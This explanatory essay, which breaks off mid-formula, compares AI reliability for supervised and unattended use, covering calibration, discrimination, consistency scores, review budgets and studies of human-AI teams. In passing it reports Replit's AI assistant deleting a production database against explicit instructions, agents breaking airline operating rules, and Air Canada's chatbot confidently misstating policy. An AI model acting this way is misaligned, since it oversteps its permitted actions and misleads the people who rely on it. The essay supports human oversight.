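# Reliability that helps people oversee AI and reliability that lets AI work alone

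## What reliability means when a person checks the work and when nobody does

When people call an AI system reliable, they may mean that it usually gets things right or that a user can tell when it has got something wrong. A system can have one of these qualities without the other, and which matters more depends on whether anybody checks the work before it takes effect. This matters in practice because companies now use language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) both with and without such checks. Some serve as assistants whose suggestions a person reads, while others work as agents that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps, often with nobody watching.

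Oversight is a person's ability to accept, check, correct or reject an AI's output before it takes effect. For example, if a chatbot tells a bookkeeper that a client can deduct the full cost of a home office, the bookkeeper can accept the answer and file the return, check it against the tax code, or reject it and work the question out alone. Use is supervised when a person reviews at least part of the output before it takes effect, and unattended when nobody reviews any of it, as would happen if the chatbot filed the return itself overnight.

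What the bookkeeper does will depend a good deal on how much time, money and skill it takes to find out whether an output is right. If looking up the rule takes as long as answering the question from scratch, the chatbot saves time only if the bookkeeper accepts its answer without checking it. Experts face the same problem. On October 6, 2026, the AI company OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from one of its models. A day later it withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

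Four properties might make checking faster, or at least help the person checking know where to look. The chatbot could state a level of confidence that reflects how likely it is to be right. It could decline to answer when its answer would probably be wrong, which researchers call abstention. It could cite a source that backs the claim, so that the bookkeeper can read one paragraph of the tax code instead of searching a whole chapter. Or it could set out its reasoning clearly enough for a reader to follow the steps and find the bad one. A system's error rate can be high or low whether or not it has these properties.

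### What a success rate leaves out

The usual measure of an AI system is its success rate, or accuracy, which is the share of tasks or questions it gets right, counting every failure alike. OpenAI's researchers delegate much of their work to coding agents, and the company's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often those agents succeed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that in October 2026, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

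These are large gains in seven months. But OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. If they have become better at picking suitable tasks, that explains part of the improvement.

If a researcher hands over ten of the shorter tasks, about four or five will come back finished, going by the October figure of 46%, but the researcher can't tell from that figure which ones. Splitting the average by type of work helps a little. OpenAI estimated that between August 1 and October 18, agents working unaided succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Those estimates cover a different period from the October figure, and EconoTimes doesn't tie them to tasks of any particular length, so they can't be read as the high and low ends of the 46% average. A manager with these numbers would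 probably watch the serving code more closely, but would still have to find out which tasks of each type had succeeded.

The rate also depends on what counts as a success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports an earlier OpenAI finding that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. If success means finishing without help, a job that needed one correction is a failure, though it may have been well worth the researcher's effort. A single percentage can therefore understate how useful an agent is under supervision. It can also overstate how safe the agent is to leave alone, because a deleted file counts as one failure, the same as a wrongly formatted table.

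### Confidence that is right only on average

Having the system attach a confidence to each answer is one way to get more information than an average provides. This can succeed or fail in two separate ways.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. If a well-calibrated system gives a thousand answers at 80% confidence, about 800 of them are right. To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share that were right. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. A score of zero is perfect. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) imagine a software team that lets an agent block any code change it flags as faulty with more than 85% confidence. After a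 month, the team discovers that the agent's 90% warnings are right only 55% of the time and that the rule has blocked dozens of good changes.

Discrimination is how well stated confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

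A system can be well calibrated without ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, because all its answers fall into one bin and the confidence in that bin matches the accuracy. But its AUC, counting ties as half, is 0.5. A reviewer who has time to check only thirty of a hundred such answers has to pick them at random, and on average catches nine of the thirty mistakes. If the system had the same success rate but a perfect ranking, the reviewer could catch all thirty mistakes by checking the thirty lowest-ranked answers.

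Poor calibration is easier to work around than poor discrimination. If a system overstates its confidence everywhere but tends to give its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, a person can ignore the percentages, review the least confident half and let the rest through. Some scoring rules, such as the Brier score, combine calibration and discrimination into one number, which makes systems easier to compare but can hide which of the two a system lacks.

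### Four dimensions of agent reliability

Engineers mean more than confidence by reliability. They classically define it as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, argue that nobody can yet apply this definition directly to AI agents, because "failure" is ambiguous when an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, and because there is no fixed list of the web pages, tools and requests an agent will meet. They instead propose twelve measurements under four headings, drawn from practice in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control.

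Consistency is the extent to which an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness is how well it holds up when conditions change, such as when a tool times out, a database changes its date format, or a user rephrases a request. Predictability covers calibration and discrimination. The group uses its fourth heading, safety, in a narrow sense that amounts to bounded severity, meaning how often the agent breaks its operating rules and how much harm follows when it does.

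The consistency measure is based on running the agent several times on each task. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the variance of the yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. The score for the task is 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25, which simplifies to (2p − 1)². A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task that it solves half the time scores 0. The agent's score is the mean over all tasks.

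Two agents can both have a success rate of 60% but differ in consistency. One always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, so each task and the agent overall score 1. The other has a 60% chance of solving each task, so each task scores (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04. The table also shows what would happen over five runs, assuming the runs are independent.

| | Always solves the same 60% of tasks | Has a 60% chance on every task |
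|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Consistency score | 1 | 0.04 |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 60% | 99% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 60% | 8% |

Rabanser and colleagues call an agent that consistently fails the same tasks far more manageable than an erratic one, and for unattended use they are surely right. Its operator can find out which tasks it fails, stop assigning those, and leave it to do the rest. The case is less clear when a person reviews the work. A reviewer who can recognize a good result at a glance might well prefer the erratic agent, rerun it whenever it fails, and end up with nearly everything done. That advantage disappears quickly if each check takes an hour. How much consistency matters to a supervisor therefore depends heavily on how long each check takes. An unattended system can't make up for inconsistency with reruns in this way, because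 nobody checks its results.

The Princeton group took these measurements on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In tau-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer-service representative, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Earlier researchers had found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks alone improved the agents' measured calibration, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

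The group ran each model on every task five times, with deliberate randomness turned off where the provider allowed it. It also reworded the instructions five ways, injected faults into tool calls with a 20% probability, and altered data formats. After each task, it asked the agent to rate its own confidence from 0 to 100. An ordinary customer can use this method, whereas most of the more refined ones need access to a model's internals or extra training data.

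Accuracy climbed steadily over the two years. The overall reliability score, an equal average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on tau-bench and barely changed on GAIA. Consistency of outcome stayed low in all models, including the newest, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on it. The paper suggests that larger models may vary more from run to run because they have more routes to a solution. Agents tended to pick similar kinds of action each time but in a different order.

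Running each task only five times biases the consistency score upward. An agent with a true 60% chance of success on every task would average about 0.23 instead of 0.04. The bias therefore can't explain why the agents scored so poorly.

The results for confidence are more mixed. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved only on tau-bench. On GAIA it stagnated, and in some of the latest models it got worse, so newer agents estimate their overall success rate better but are no better at picking out the tasks they will fail. Despite the improvement on tau-bench, when Rabanser and colleagues checked whether dropping an agent's least confident answers would raise its accuracy there, most models did no better than dropping answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability. Nearly all the agents were also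 severely overconfident on that benchmark. On GAIA, most models could already sort their answers to some degree, so their confidence would be more useful to a reviewer there, even though discrimination has not improved.

Robustness also varied with the type of change. Agents coped well with tool failures and changed formats, though the researchers think their tests cover only some of the disruptions that occur in real deployments. Rewording the instructions had a much larger effect, and accuracy dropped markedly for several models on GAIA. The most recent models broke the rules much less often than their predecessors, and most violations were minor. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations.

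These results come from two benchmarks, one of them very small. Each used a single software setup around the model, and another language model judged how severe the failures were. The general pattern of accuracy outpacing consistency seems fairly secure for these tasks, but a ranking of particular models based on 26 airline requests is less trustworthy.

### Taking the reviewer away

Rabanser and colleagues argue that moderate reliability may be enough when a person supervises the AI. A coding assistant's inconsistent suggestion is "merely annoying, not dangerous", because a programmer has to approve it. They credit this approval step with the wide adoption of coding assistants that are far from perfect. Without it, the same mistake goes straight into the product. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest could be a useful assistant but an unacceptable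 autonomous system.

That seems right, but it depends heavily on the reviewer. A person who approves suggestions without reading them provides no protection, and one who reads every line may spend more time than the assistant saves. A less accurate system can also be the better assistant when its mistakes are easier to catch.

When a system runs unattended, the other dimensions of reliability have to prevent the errors a reviewer would have caught. Suppose an airline's agent approves refunds for three of five identical requests and denies the other two. A supervisor who reads the decisions can correct the inconsistency. Without that review, customers in the same position get different treatment, and the airline may face a legal claim. Robustness matters because people test a system under one set of conditions and then run it under another. If the flight database starts listing dates in a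 new format, a human travel agent will notice a departure in the wrong month, but an unattended agent that misreads the date will buy the ticket.

Bounded severity matters most where nobody can undo the damage. If two file-management agents each had an 80% success rate, but one sometimes put a document in the wrong folder and the other had twice deleted documents permanently, an office would treat the second agent's failures as more serious. In a similar case, the software company Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues leave severity out of their overall score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Aviation regulators also treat catastrophic failures separately, with a target of no more than one in a billion flight hours.

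When a company doesn't check its chatbot's answers, the checking can fall to customers, as it did in the Air Canada case. The airline's public chatbot told a customer, without expressing any doubt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after he had traveled. He bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, but the airline refused the refund because its policy ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that the customer should have verified the information elsewhere. The tribunal rejected this defense and ordered the airline to pay damages.

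### Whether better models make the distinction moot

Rabanser and colleagues argue that rising accuracy would make separate measures of reliability unnecessary only if it reached 100%. A model that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by stating 100% confidence every time. Current models remain far from perfect on realistic agent tasks, and researchers keep building harder tests as models improve. Until models are perfect, two with equal accuracy can differ in a way that matters to an operator, because one may fail on the same tasks every time and the other on a different set each time.

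Under the consistency formula, an agent with a given success rate scores lowest when it has the same chance of success on every task. That minimum is 0.04 at a 60% success rate, 0.81 at 95%, and 0.96 at 99%. The critics are therefore right that higher accuracy forces consistency up. But the remaining inconsistency may still be too much for unattended use. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every task will fail about ten times in a thousand, and nobody can predict from its past record which tasks those will be.

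Google DeepMind has since tested models on easy tasks, where the objection should be strongest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released on November 24, tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in 136 families of four close variants, and under the strictest score a model gets credit for a family only if it answers every variant correctly on every try.

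The top five models answered between 96% and 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and with repeated tries they could find a right answer in every family. They averaged 85.8% under the strict score, which counts a family only if the model succeeds every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, so the best model slipped somewhere in about one family in thirteen. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ran from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The models are able to answer such questions but don't do so every time. Kelly and colleagues write that people can use a language model in many automated workflows only if they are highly confident that it will finish the job without failing.

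The exam favors questions that models get wrong. Each original prompt qualified only if at least one of five recent models failed it at least once in four tries, and the question writers also looked for prompts on which a failure would seem absurd. The same models would presumably fail less often on the easy questions that come up in ordinary use. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than on text and symbols. These results are therefore less worrying for a company that wants to automate its correspondence than for one that wants a model to read gauges from photographs.

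## When a less accurate AI makes the better assistant

Reviewers rarely have time to check everything an AI system produces. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie and Ye (2026) warn that AI systems in scientific work can produce candidate solutions faster than experts can review them. Which answers the reviewer checks then matters a great deal. A system that makes more mistakes can be the better assistant if it helps the reviewer see where those mistakes are likely to be.

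### A thousand answers and two hundred checks

Suppose an office gets 1,000 answers from an AI system and has time to check 200 of them. Assume for now that the reviewer finds and fixes every mistake in the answers they check. System A is right 90% of the time but gives no indication of which answers are wrong. System B is right 85% of the time, but it flags 200 answers as doubtful, and those 200 contain 130 of its 150 mistakes.

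If nobody checks the answers, A is the better system, with 100 mistakes to B's 150. If a reviewer checks 200 answers, B is better. A's reviewer has to pick answers at random, so they find and fix about 20 mistakes and leave about 80. B's reviewer checks the flagged answers, fixes 130 mistakes and leaves 20.

| Answers checked | Mistakes left with System A | Mistakes left with System B |
|---|---|---|
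| 0 | 100 | 150 |
| 100 | 90 | 85 |
| 200 | 80 | 20 |
| 400 | 60 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

B ends up with fewer mistakes than the other system once the reviewer can make about 91 checks. If the reviewer can check everything, both systems end up with none.

B would still leave fewer mistakes than A with worse flags, as long as the 200 flagged answers contained more than 70 of its 150 mistakes. The flags in the example have an AUC of about 0.89, but just over 0.66 would be enough. B's advantage also depends on the reviewer. If they fix only half the mistakes they check, 85 remain with B and 90 with A, and if they fix fewer than about 45%, A is the better system again.

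Random checks are also a poor way to find out whether A's work is sound. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) simulated such audits and found them least informative when a document is mostly right but has a few hidden errors. For example, if two claims in a hundred-claim report are wrong, a reviewer who checks 20 claims at random will miss both nearly two-thirds of the time. The problem gets worse as systems improve, because a random check is less likely to catch rarer mistakes.

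The example counts all mistakes as equally bad, but they seldom are. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that reviewers should also consider how much a wrong answer matters, whether they can do anything about it, and what resources the check requires. However, in its benchmark test with a review budget of 20%, ranking answers only by how likely they were to be wrong performed nearly the same on wrong-answer exposure as a ranking that included the other factors. The fuller ranking did better on a second measure, which depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which kinds of mistake a reviewer can act on.

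### Giving up accuracy where nobody relies on it

The idea that a more accurate AI can be less useful predates today's chatbots. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues gave an early statement of it in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020). They modeled a person who sees an AI's recommendation and confidence, then either accepts the recommendation or ignores it and solves the problem alone.

A right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one costs β points. Solving the problem takes effort worth λ points, and the person who makes that effort is right with probability a. Accepting the recommendation is then the better choice whenever the AI's confidence is at least

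a − λ/(1 + β).

If the person is always right, a mistake loses 1 point and the effort takes away half a point, then this threshold is 0.75. Below it, the person discards the AI's answer, so it doesn't matter whether the answer was right. A developer could therefore let accuracy fall on those cases in exchange for more right answers above the threshold. Ordinary training doesn't make this trade because it rewards improvement on every case.

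Bansal and colleagues retrained simple classifiers to improve the score of a human-AI team, even if the AI became less accurate. They tested them with simulated people on two synthetic datasets and four real ones covering lending, reoffending and deaths in hospital. On a synthetic dataset built to illustrate the point, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 86% to 69%, while the team's average score rose from 0.593 to 0.654. On the real datasets, the team's expected score, calculated from the AI's stated probabilities, usually rose, but its score based on the actual outcomes fell on all four. The paper makes a good case that the most accurate AI isn't always the best teammate, but it doesn't offer a dependable way to train a better one.

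It also gives an example of an accurate AI that is worse than no AI. On one of the lending datasets, the most accurate linear classifier was right 73% of the time and gave the team an expected score of 0.487. A person working without it would have scored 0.5.

### When to follow the AI

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, worked out how much a person gains from an AI whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They call this ability metacognitive sensitivity, which is another name for discrimination.

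Their AI is right with probability θ and attaches a confidence to each answer. They convert confidence to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. On that scale, the AI's confidence in its right answers follows a bell curve centered on μ₁, and its confidence in its wrong answers follows another centered on μ₀. Both curves have the same width, σ. The separation between them is

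d = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ.

If d is zero, the curves coincide and confidence carries no information. The AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve to the left of x. An AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a d of about 1, and an AUC of 0.99 to a d of about 3.3.

The AI assists a person who is right with probability c. At some level of AI confidence, which Li and Steyvers call the switch point, the AI is as likely to be right as the person. The person should follow the AI above that point and keep their own answer below it. When the AI and the person are equally accurate overall, the switch point is midway between the two curves. It is lower if the AI is more accurate, so the person follows the AI more often, and higher if the person is more accurate.

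The accuracy of the person's final answers is then

θ[1 − Φ(r)] + c[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)],

where r = (logit c − logit θ)/d − d/2, and logit means the log-odds of a probability. The first term covers the AI's right answers that the person follows. The second covers the questions on which the person keeps their own answer, multiplied by their chance of getting those right.

The table applies the formula to 1,000 questions for a person who is right 55% of the time and might work with either of two AIs.

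| Per 1,000 questions | AI right 55%, AUC 0.99 | AI right 66%, AUC 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers the person follows | 523 | 549 |
| Wrong AI answers the person follows | 22 | 165 |
| Questions the person answers alone | 455 | 286 |
| Right answers among those | 250 | 157 |
| Total right | 773 | 706 |

The person gets about 77% of answers right with the less accurate AI and about 71% with the more accurate one. Nearly all of the difference comes from the AI's wrong answers. The person follows 22 of them with the less accurate AI and 165 with the more accurate one. The less accurate AI's AUC could fall from 0.99 to about 0.90 before the two results were equal.

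### A test with colored dots

Li and Steyvers then ran an experiment with 110 people recruited online. In each trial, participants watched a three-second animation of falling dots in four colors, with 150 of one color and 100 of each of the others, and said which color was the most common. They gave a first answer and their confidence in it, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their mind. After each of the 100 trials, they learned the right answer.

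The researchers assigned each participant to one of five AIs. The last column of the table is the formula's prediction from each group's own starting accuracy.

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

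People who worked with an AI that was 55% accurate reached 78% accuracy, nine points more than those who worked with a 66% accurate AI with an AUC of 0.76. They started two points higher, which explains only a little of the gap. They also did better than people who worked with a 66% accurate AI with an AUC of 0.89, by a smaller but statistically significant margin. Working alone, the 55% accurate AI would have been the least accurate of the five.

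The formula's predictions are close, though the fit may be partly luck. This version assumes a person is equally confident on every question, but participants could presumably tell that some animations were easier than others. That knowledge should have put them above the prediction, while imperfect use of the AI's confidence should have pulled them below it. With only 21 to 23 people in each group, the experiment can't separate the two effects.

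### Whether people use confidence this well

The formula assumes an ideal observer, someone who knows how often the AI is right at each level of confidence and always acts on that knowledge. Li and Steyvers say it therefore gives an upper bound. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), a follow-up with 200 people, measured how close people get. Participants had to use an AI's confidence alone to judge whether it was right, because the dot counts were identical and looking at the dots couldn't help. Over 50 trials, their accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten to 86% in the last ten with a standard AI, and from 55% to 87% with an overconfident one. An ideal observer would have reached 97%.

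People can evidently learn to discount an AI that overstates its confidence. They had much more trouble when high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of the participants in that group never learned to adjust for it. But all the participants got immediate feedback on every answer, which most jobs don't provide. A bookkeeper may not hear about a wrong deduction until the tax office audits the client two years later.

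People did worse on a more realistic task. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid people to judge whether statements were true or false, with a web search available. Participants were right 68.9% of the time without AI help and 72.3% when they also saw the AI's calibrated probability that the statement was true. They would have been right about 73% of the time if they had just followed the AI, and an ideal observer would never do worse than the better of the person and the AI. Participants trusted their own information too much and made less effort when the AI was confident.

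Experts can also fail to benefit from an AI that is more accurate than most of them. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 radiologists an AI's predictions about chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average. Diagnoses got better when the AI's predictions were confident and worse when they were uncertain. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments, although both were based largely on the same image.

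The formula also assumes that the person is as likely to be right on the questions the AI gets wrong as on all the others. If a blurry X-ray misleads them both, the person will correct fewer of the AI's mistakes than the formula predicts. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, examined this with 4,000 pairings of people and image classifiers. Combining the partners' answers and confidence beat the better partner by 4.2 percentage points when their errors overlapped little, but by only 0.3 points, indistinguishable from zero, when they overlapped a lot. The exact overlap at which combining stops helping is doubtful, because the paper's formula for it holds only near chance accuracy and gives an impossible correlation of 3.2 when both partners are right 80% of the time. But the pattern in the data is clear, and it may help explain why human-AI combinations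 beat the better partner in only 30% of cases in a meta-analysis the paper cites.

Better calibration doesn't solve this problem. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) shows that two partners can both be calibrated and still lack the information to decide whose answer to use, because that depends on when one is right given what the other predicts. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes user studies that are consistent with this, including one in which people tended to do better when researchers deliberately skewed the AI's confidence.

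Another reason for caution is that the researchers chose a near-perfect signal for the dot experiment, with an AUC of 0.99, but most of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested on airline tasks had confidence that barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Buyers may also rarely have to choose between accuracy and discrimination. Li and Steyvers compared 102 variants of open language models on a reading-comprehension test and found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUC, so the more accurate models usually had more informative confidence too. Exceptions included three Llama models with low accuracy and a high AUC.

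### When the AI is far better than the person

A weak signal becomes almost useless once the AI is much more accurate than the person. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time with an AUC of 0.76, and the person is still right 55% of the time. The formula gives a joint accuracy of 95.0%, with the person adding about one right answer per 10,000 questions. The person should overrule the AI only when the signal lowers its chance of being right below 55%, and a signal this weak would do that on only about one question in 850.

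The fact-checking study suggests that some tasks are already close to this point. Its participants worked with predictions from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues later used those participants' behavior to estimate the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, and found that the best mix of AI and human judgment would be negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. They didn't run a new experiment, so the estimate doesn't account for people learning to work with a stronger model.

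A person's accuracy when working alone can be a poor guide to how well they judge an AI's answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, people alone got only slightly more than a third of the answers right. The teams got 81.7% right, compared with the roughly 75% they would have got by always picking the best AI on the team. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AI responses, so participants were mostly choosing between answers they had been shown, which presumably takes less knowledge than coming up with the answer. The AIs' accuracy was also well short of 95%, which left participants more mistakes to catch.

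### Two routes to better oversight

In the 95% case, the AI can make the person more useful in two ways. It can give them better signals of where to look, for example by stating informative confidence levels or declining to answer when it is unsure. It can also help them judge better, for example by providing a source they can read or reasoning they can follow.

If sources or reasoning raised the person's own accuracy from 55% to 90%, the formula would give a joint accuracy of about 95.8%, even with the same weak signal. The table shows the mistakes left in 1,000 answers under each combination.

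| AI right 95% of the time | Person right 55% | Person right 90% |
|---|---|---|
| AUC 0.76 | 50 | 42 |
| AUC 0.99 | 31 | 11 |

The two improvements help more together than separately, because a good signal helps the person find mistakes and a good judge can fix more of them. The table isn't a good basis for ranking them, since an AUC of 0.99 would be hard to achieve in a real system.

Sources and reasoning can also make each check faster. In the 1,000-answer example, halving the time per check would let the reviewer do 400 checks instead of 200. That would cut System A's remaining mistakes from 80 to 60 but System B's only from 20 to 15, so faster checks help most when answers aren't flagged. In Bansal and colleagues' model, lowering the effort of solving the problem from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the acceptance threshold from 0.75 to 0.95, so the person accepts much less of the AI's advice unchecked.

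Nie and Ye's system looks for specific errors in a proposed solution, then tests whether each one is real. It is based on the idea that confirming an error can be easier than discovering it. A reviewer given a list of suspect steps knows where to look and has a narrower question to answer.

The radiologists did make better diagnoses when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have. Alex Moehring, one of the economists behind that study, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that developers might train AI systems to focus on information people aren't already using. The aim would be "the best possible AI tool for humans", which may differ from the best possible AI tool.

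Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried both routes in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They had people and an AI fact-checker judge 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the people, by majority vote, 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%. Using the people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The people judged the sentences without help, so the gain came entirely from choosing which sentences to leave to them.

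The team then gave some raters help with the 280 hard sentences. Raters who saw the AI's search results and quoted evidence, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for those without help. The evidence helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Raters who saw the verdict together with the AI's confidence or reasoning did worse than raters without help on the sentences the AI got wrong.

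Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with evidence and majority voting, though practice may account for part of that because Jain and colleagues used the same pool of raters throughout. In a later round, AI combined with unaided people reached 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

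## Stated confidence and whether it separates right answers from wrong ones

A language model's confidence can show up in three places. The first is its internal probabilities. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, such as 97% to "Paris". The second is a number in the answer itself, such as "I'm 80% sure". The model generates that number like any other text, so it may not match the internal probability. The third is ordinary wording, such as "probably" or "I think", which is all that most users see.

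The three can differ widely for the same decision. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to pick it out of 24 similar ones that the person can't see. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the right piece in 53% of 554 placements. Its internal probability for the piece it chose averaged 97%. When the researchers separately asked it to spread its confidence over all the pieces, it gave the chosen piece 55% on average. It rarely expressed doubt in its messages to the person.

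Customers can't always choose which of these to use. The researchers couldn't get internal probabilities for the newer GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so they could use only stated numbers and wording.

### Scoring ten answers

Suppose a chatbot answers ten tax questions. It states 90% confidence in five of its answers, and three of those are right. It states 60% confidence in the other five, and two of those are right.

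Expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy. Here the gap is 30 points in one bin and 20 in the other, so the ECE is 0.25. The Brier score counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, squares the difference between that number and the stated confidence, and averages the squares over all the answers. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. The chatbot's Brier score over its ten answers is 0.305, and lower is better.

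The table compares the chatbot's original confidence with two other ways of labeling the same ten answers.

| Confidence attached to the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.25 | 0.305 | 0.60 |
| 60% and 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Like the system that attached 70% to every answer, the 50% labels have a perfect ECE but don't help a reviewer. Their Brier score is also almost as good as the best in the table, so anyone buying a system for supervised use should ask for the AUC as well.

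The Brier score does have one great advantage, which is that exaggeration doesn't pay. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the system states a confidence q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on what the system states. The other term is zero only when q equals p, so the system always does best by honestly stating p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

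Many scoring rules that look reasonable aren't proper. If the penalty were the gap between confidence and outcome, rather than the square of that gap, a system with a 70% chance of being right would score better by claiming certainty. Its expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

### Why calibration is easier to repair

An office can fix the tax chatbot's calibration without changing the chatbot. Someone checks a sample of its past answers, finds that those marked "90%" are right 60% of the time and those marked "60%" are right 40% of the time, and relabels future answers to match. The ECE on answers like those in the sample falls to about zero.

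Relabeling doesn't help the reviewer find mistakes, because the answers stay in the same order and AUC depends only on the order. Two answers marked 90% will both become 60%, even if one is right and the other is wrong. The reviewer needs information beyond the original number to tell them apart.

Poelitz and colleagues tried a standard repair on GPT-4.1's internal probabilities. Temperature scaling divides a model's underlying scores by a constant, which makes extreme probabilities more moderate. It cut the ECE from 0.44 to 0.16, but the AUC went from 0.64 to 0.62. (Simple relabeling would have left it at exactly 0.64, but this version also rescaled the probabilities across the candidate pieces, which changed the order slightly.)

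Relabeling confidence scores can sometimes improve the overall ranking by using new information, such as the subject of a question. If a chatbot's 90% answers are nearly always right on geography but right only half the time on tax, relabeling each subject separately will rank those geography answers above the tax ones. A developer can also look for a better signal, for instance by training a second model to judge the first one's answers.

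The puzzle experiments suggest why a better signal can be hard to find. When the researchers made the instructions vaguer, the models made more errors and also reported more uncertainty. When the researchers filled the board with pieces resembling the right one, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but reported uncertainty barely changed. The models tended to switch to a look-alike and were almost as confident in it as they had been in the original piece. Their reported uncertainty evidently reflected vague instructions, but often didn't reflect confusion between similar pieces.

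### Rewarding honest confidence in training

Developers can also try to train the model to have more accurate confidence. Today's reasoning models learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a sound solution, and a confident wrong answer gets the same reward as a hesitant one.

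Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed subtracting a Brier penalty. In their method, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons about the problem, gives an answer, and then reasons about how likely the answer is to be right before stating a confidence q. The reward is

R = z − (q − z)²,

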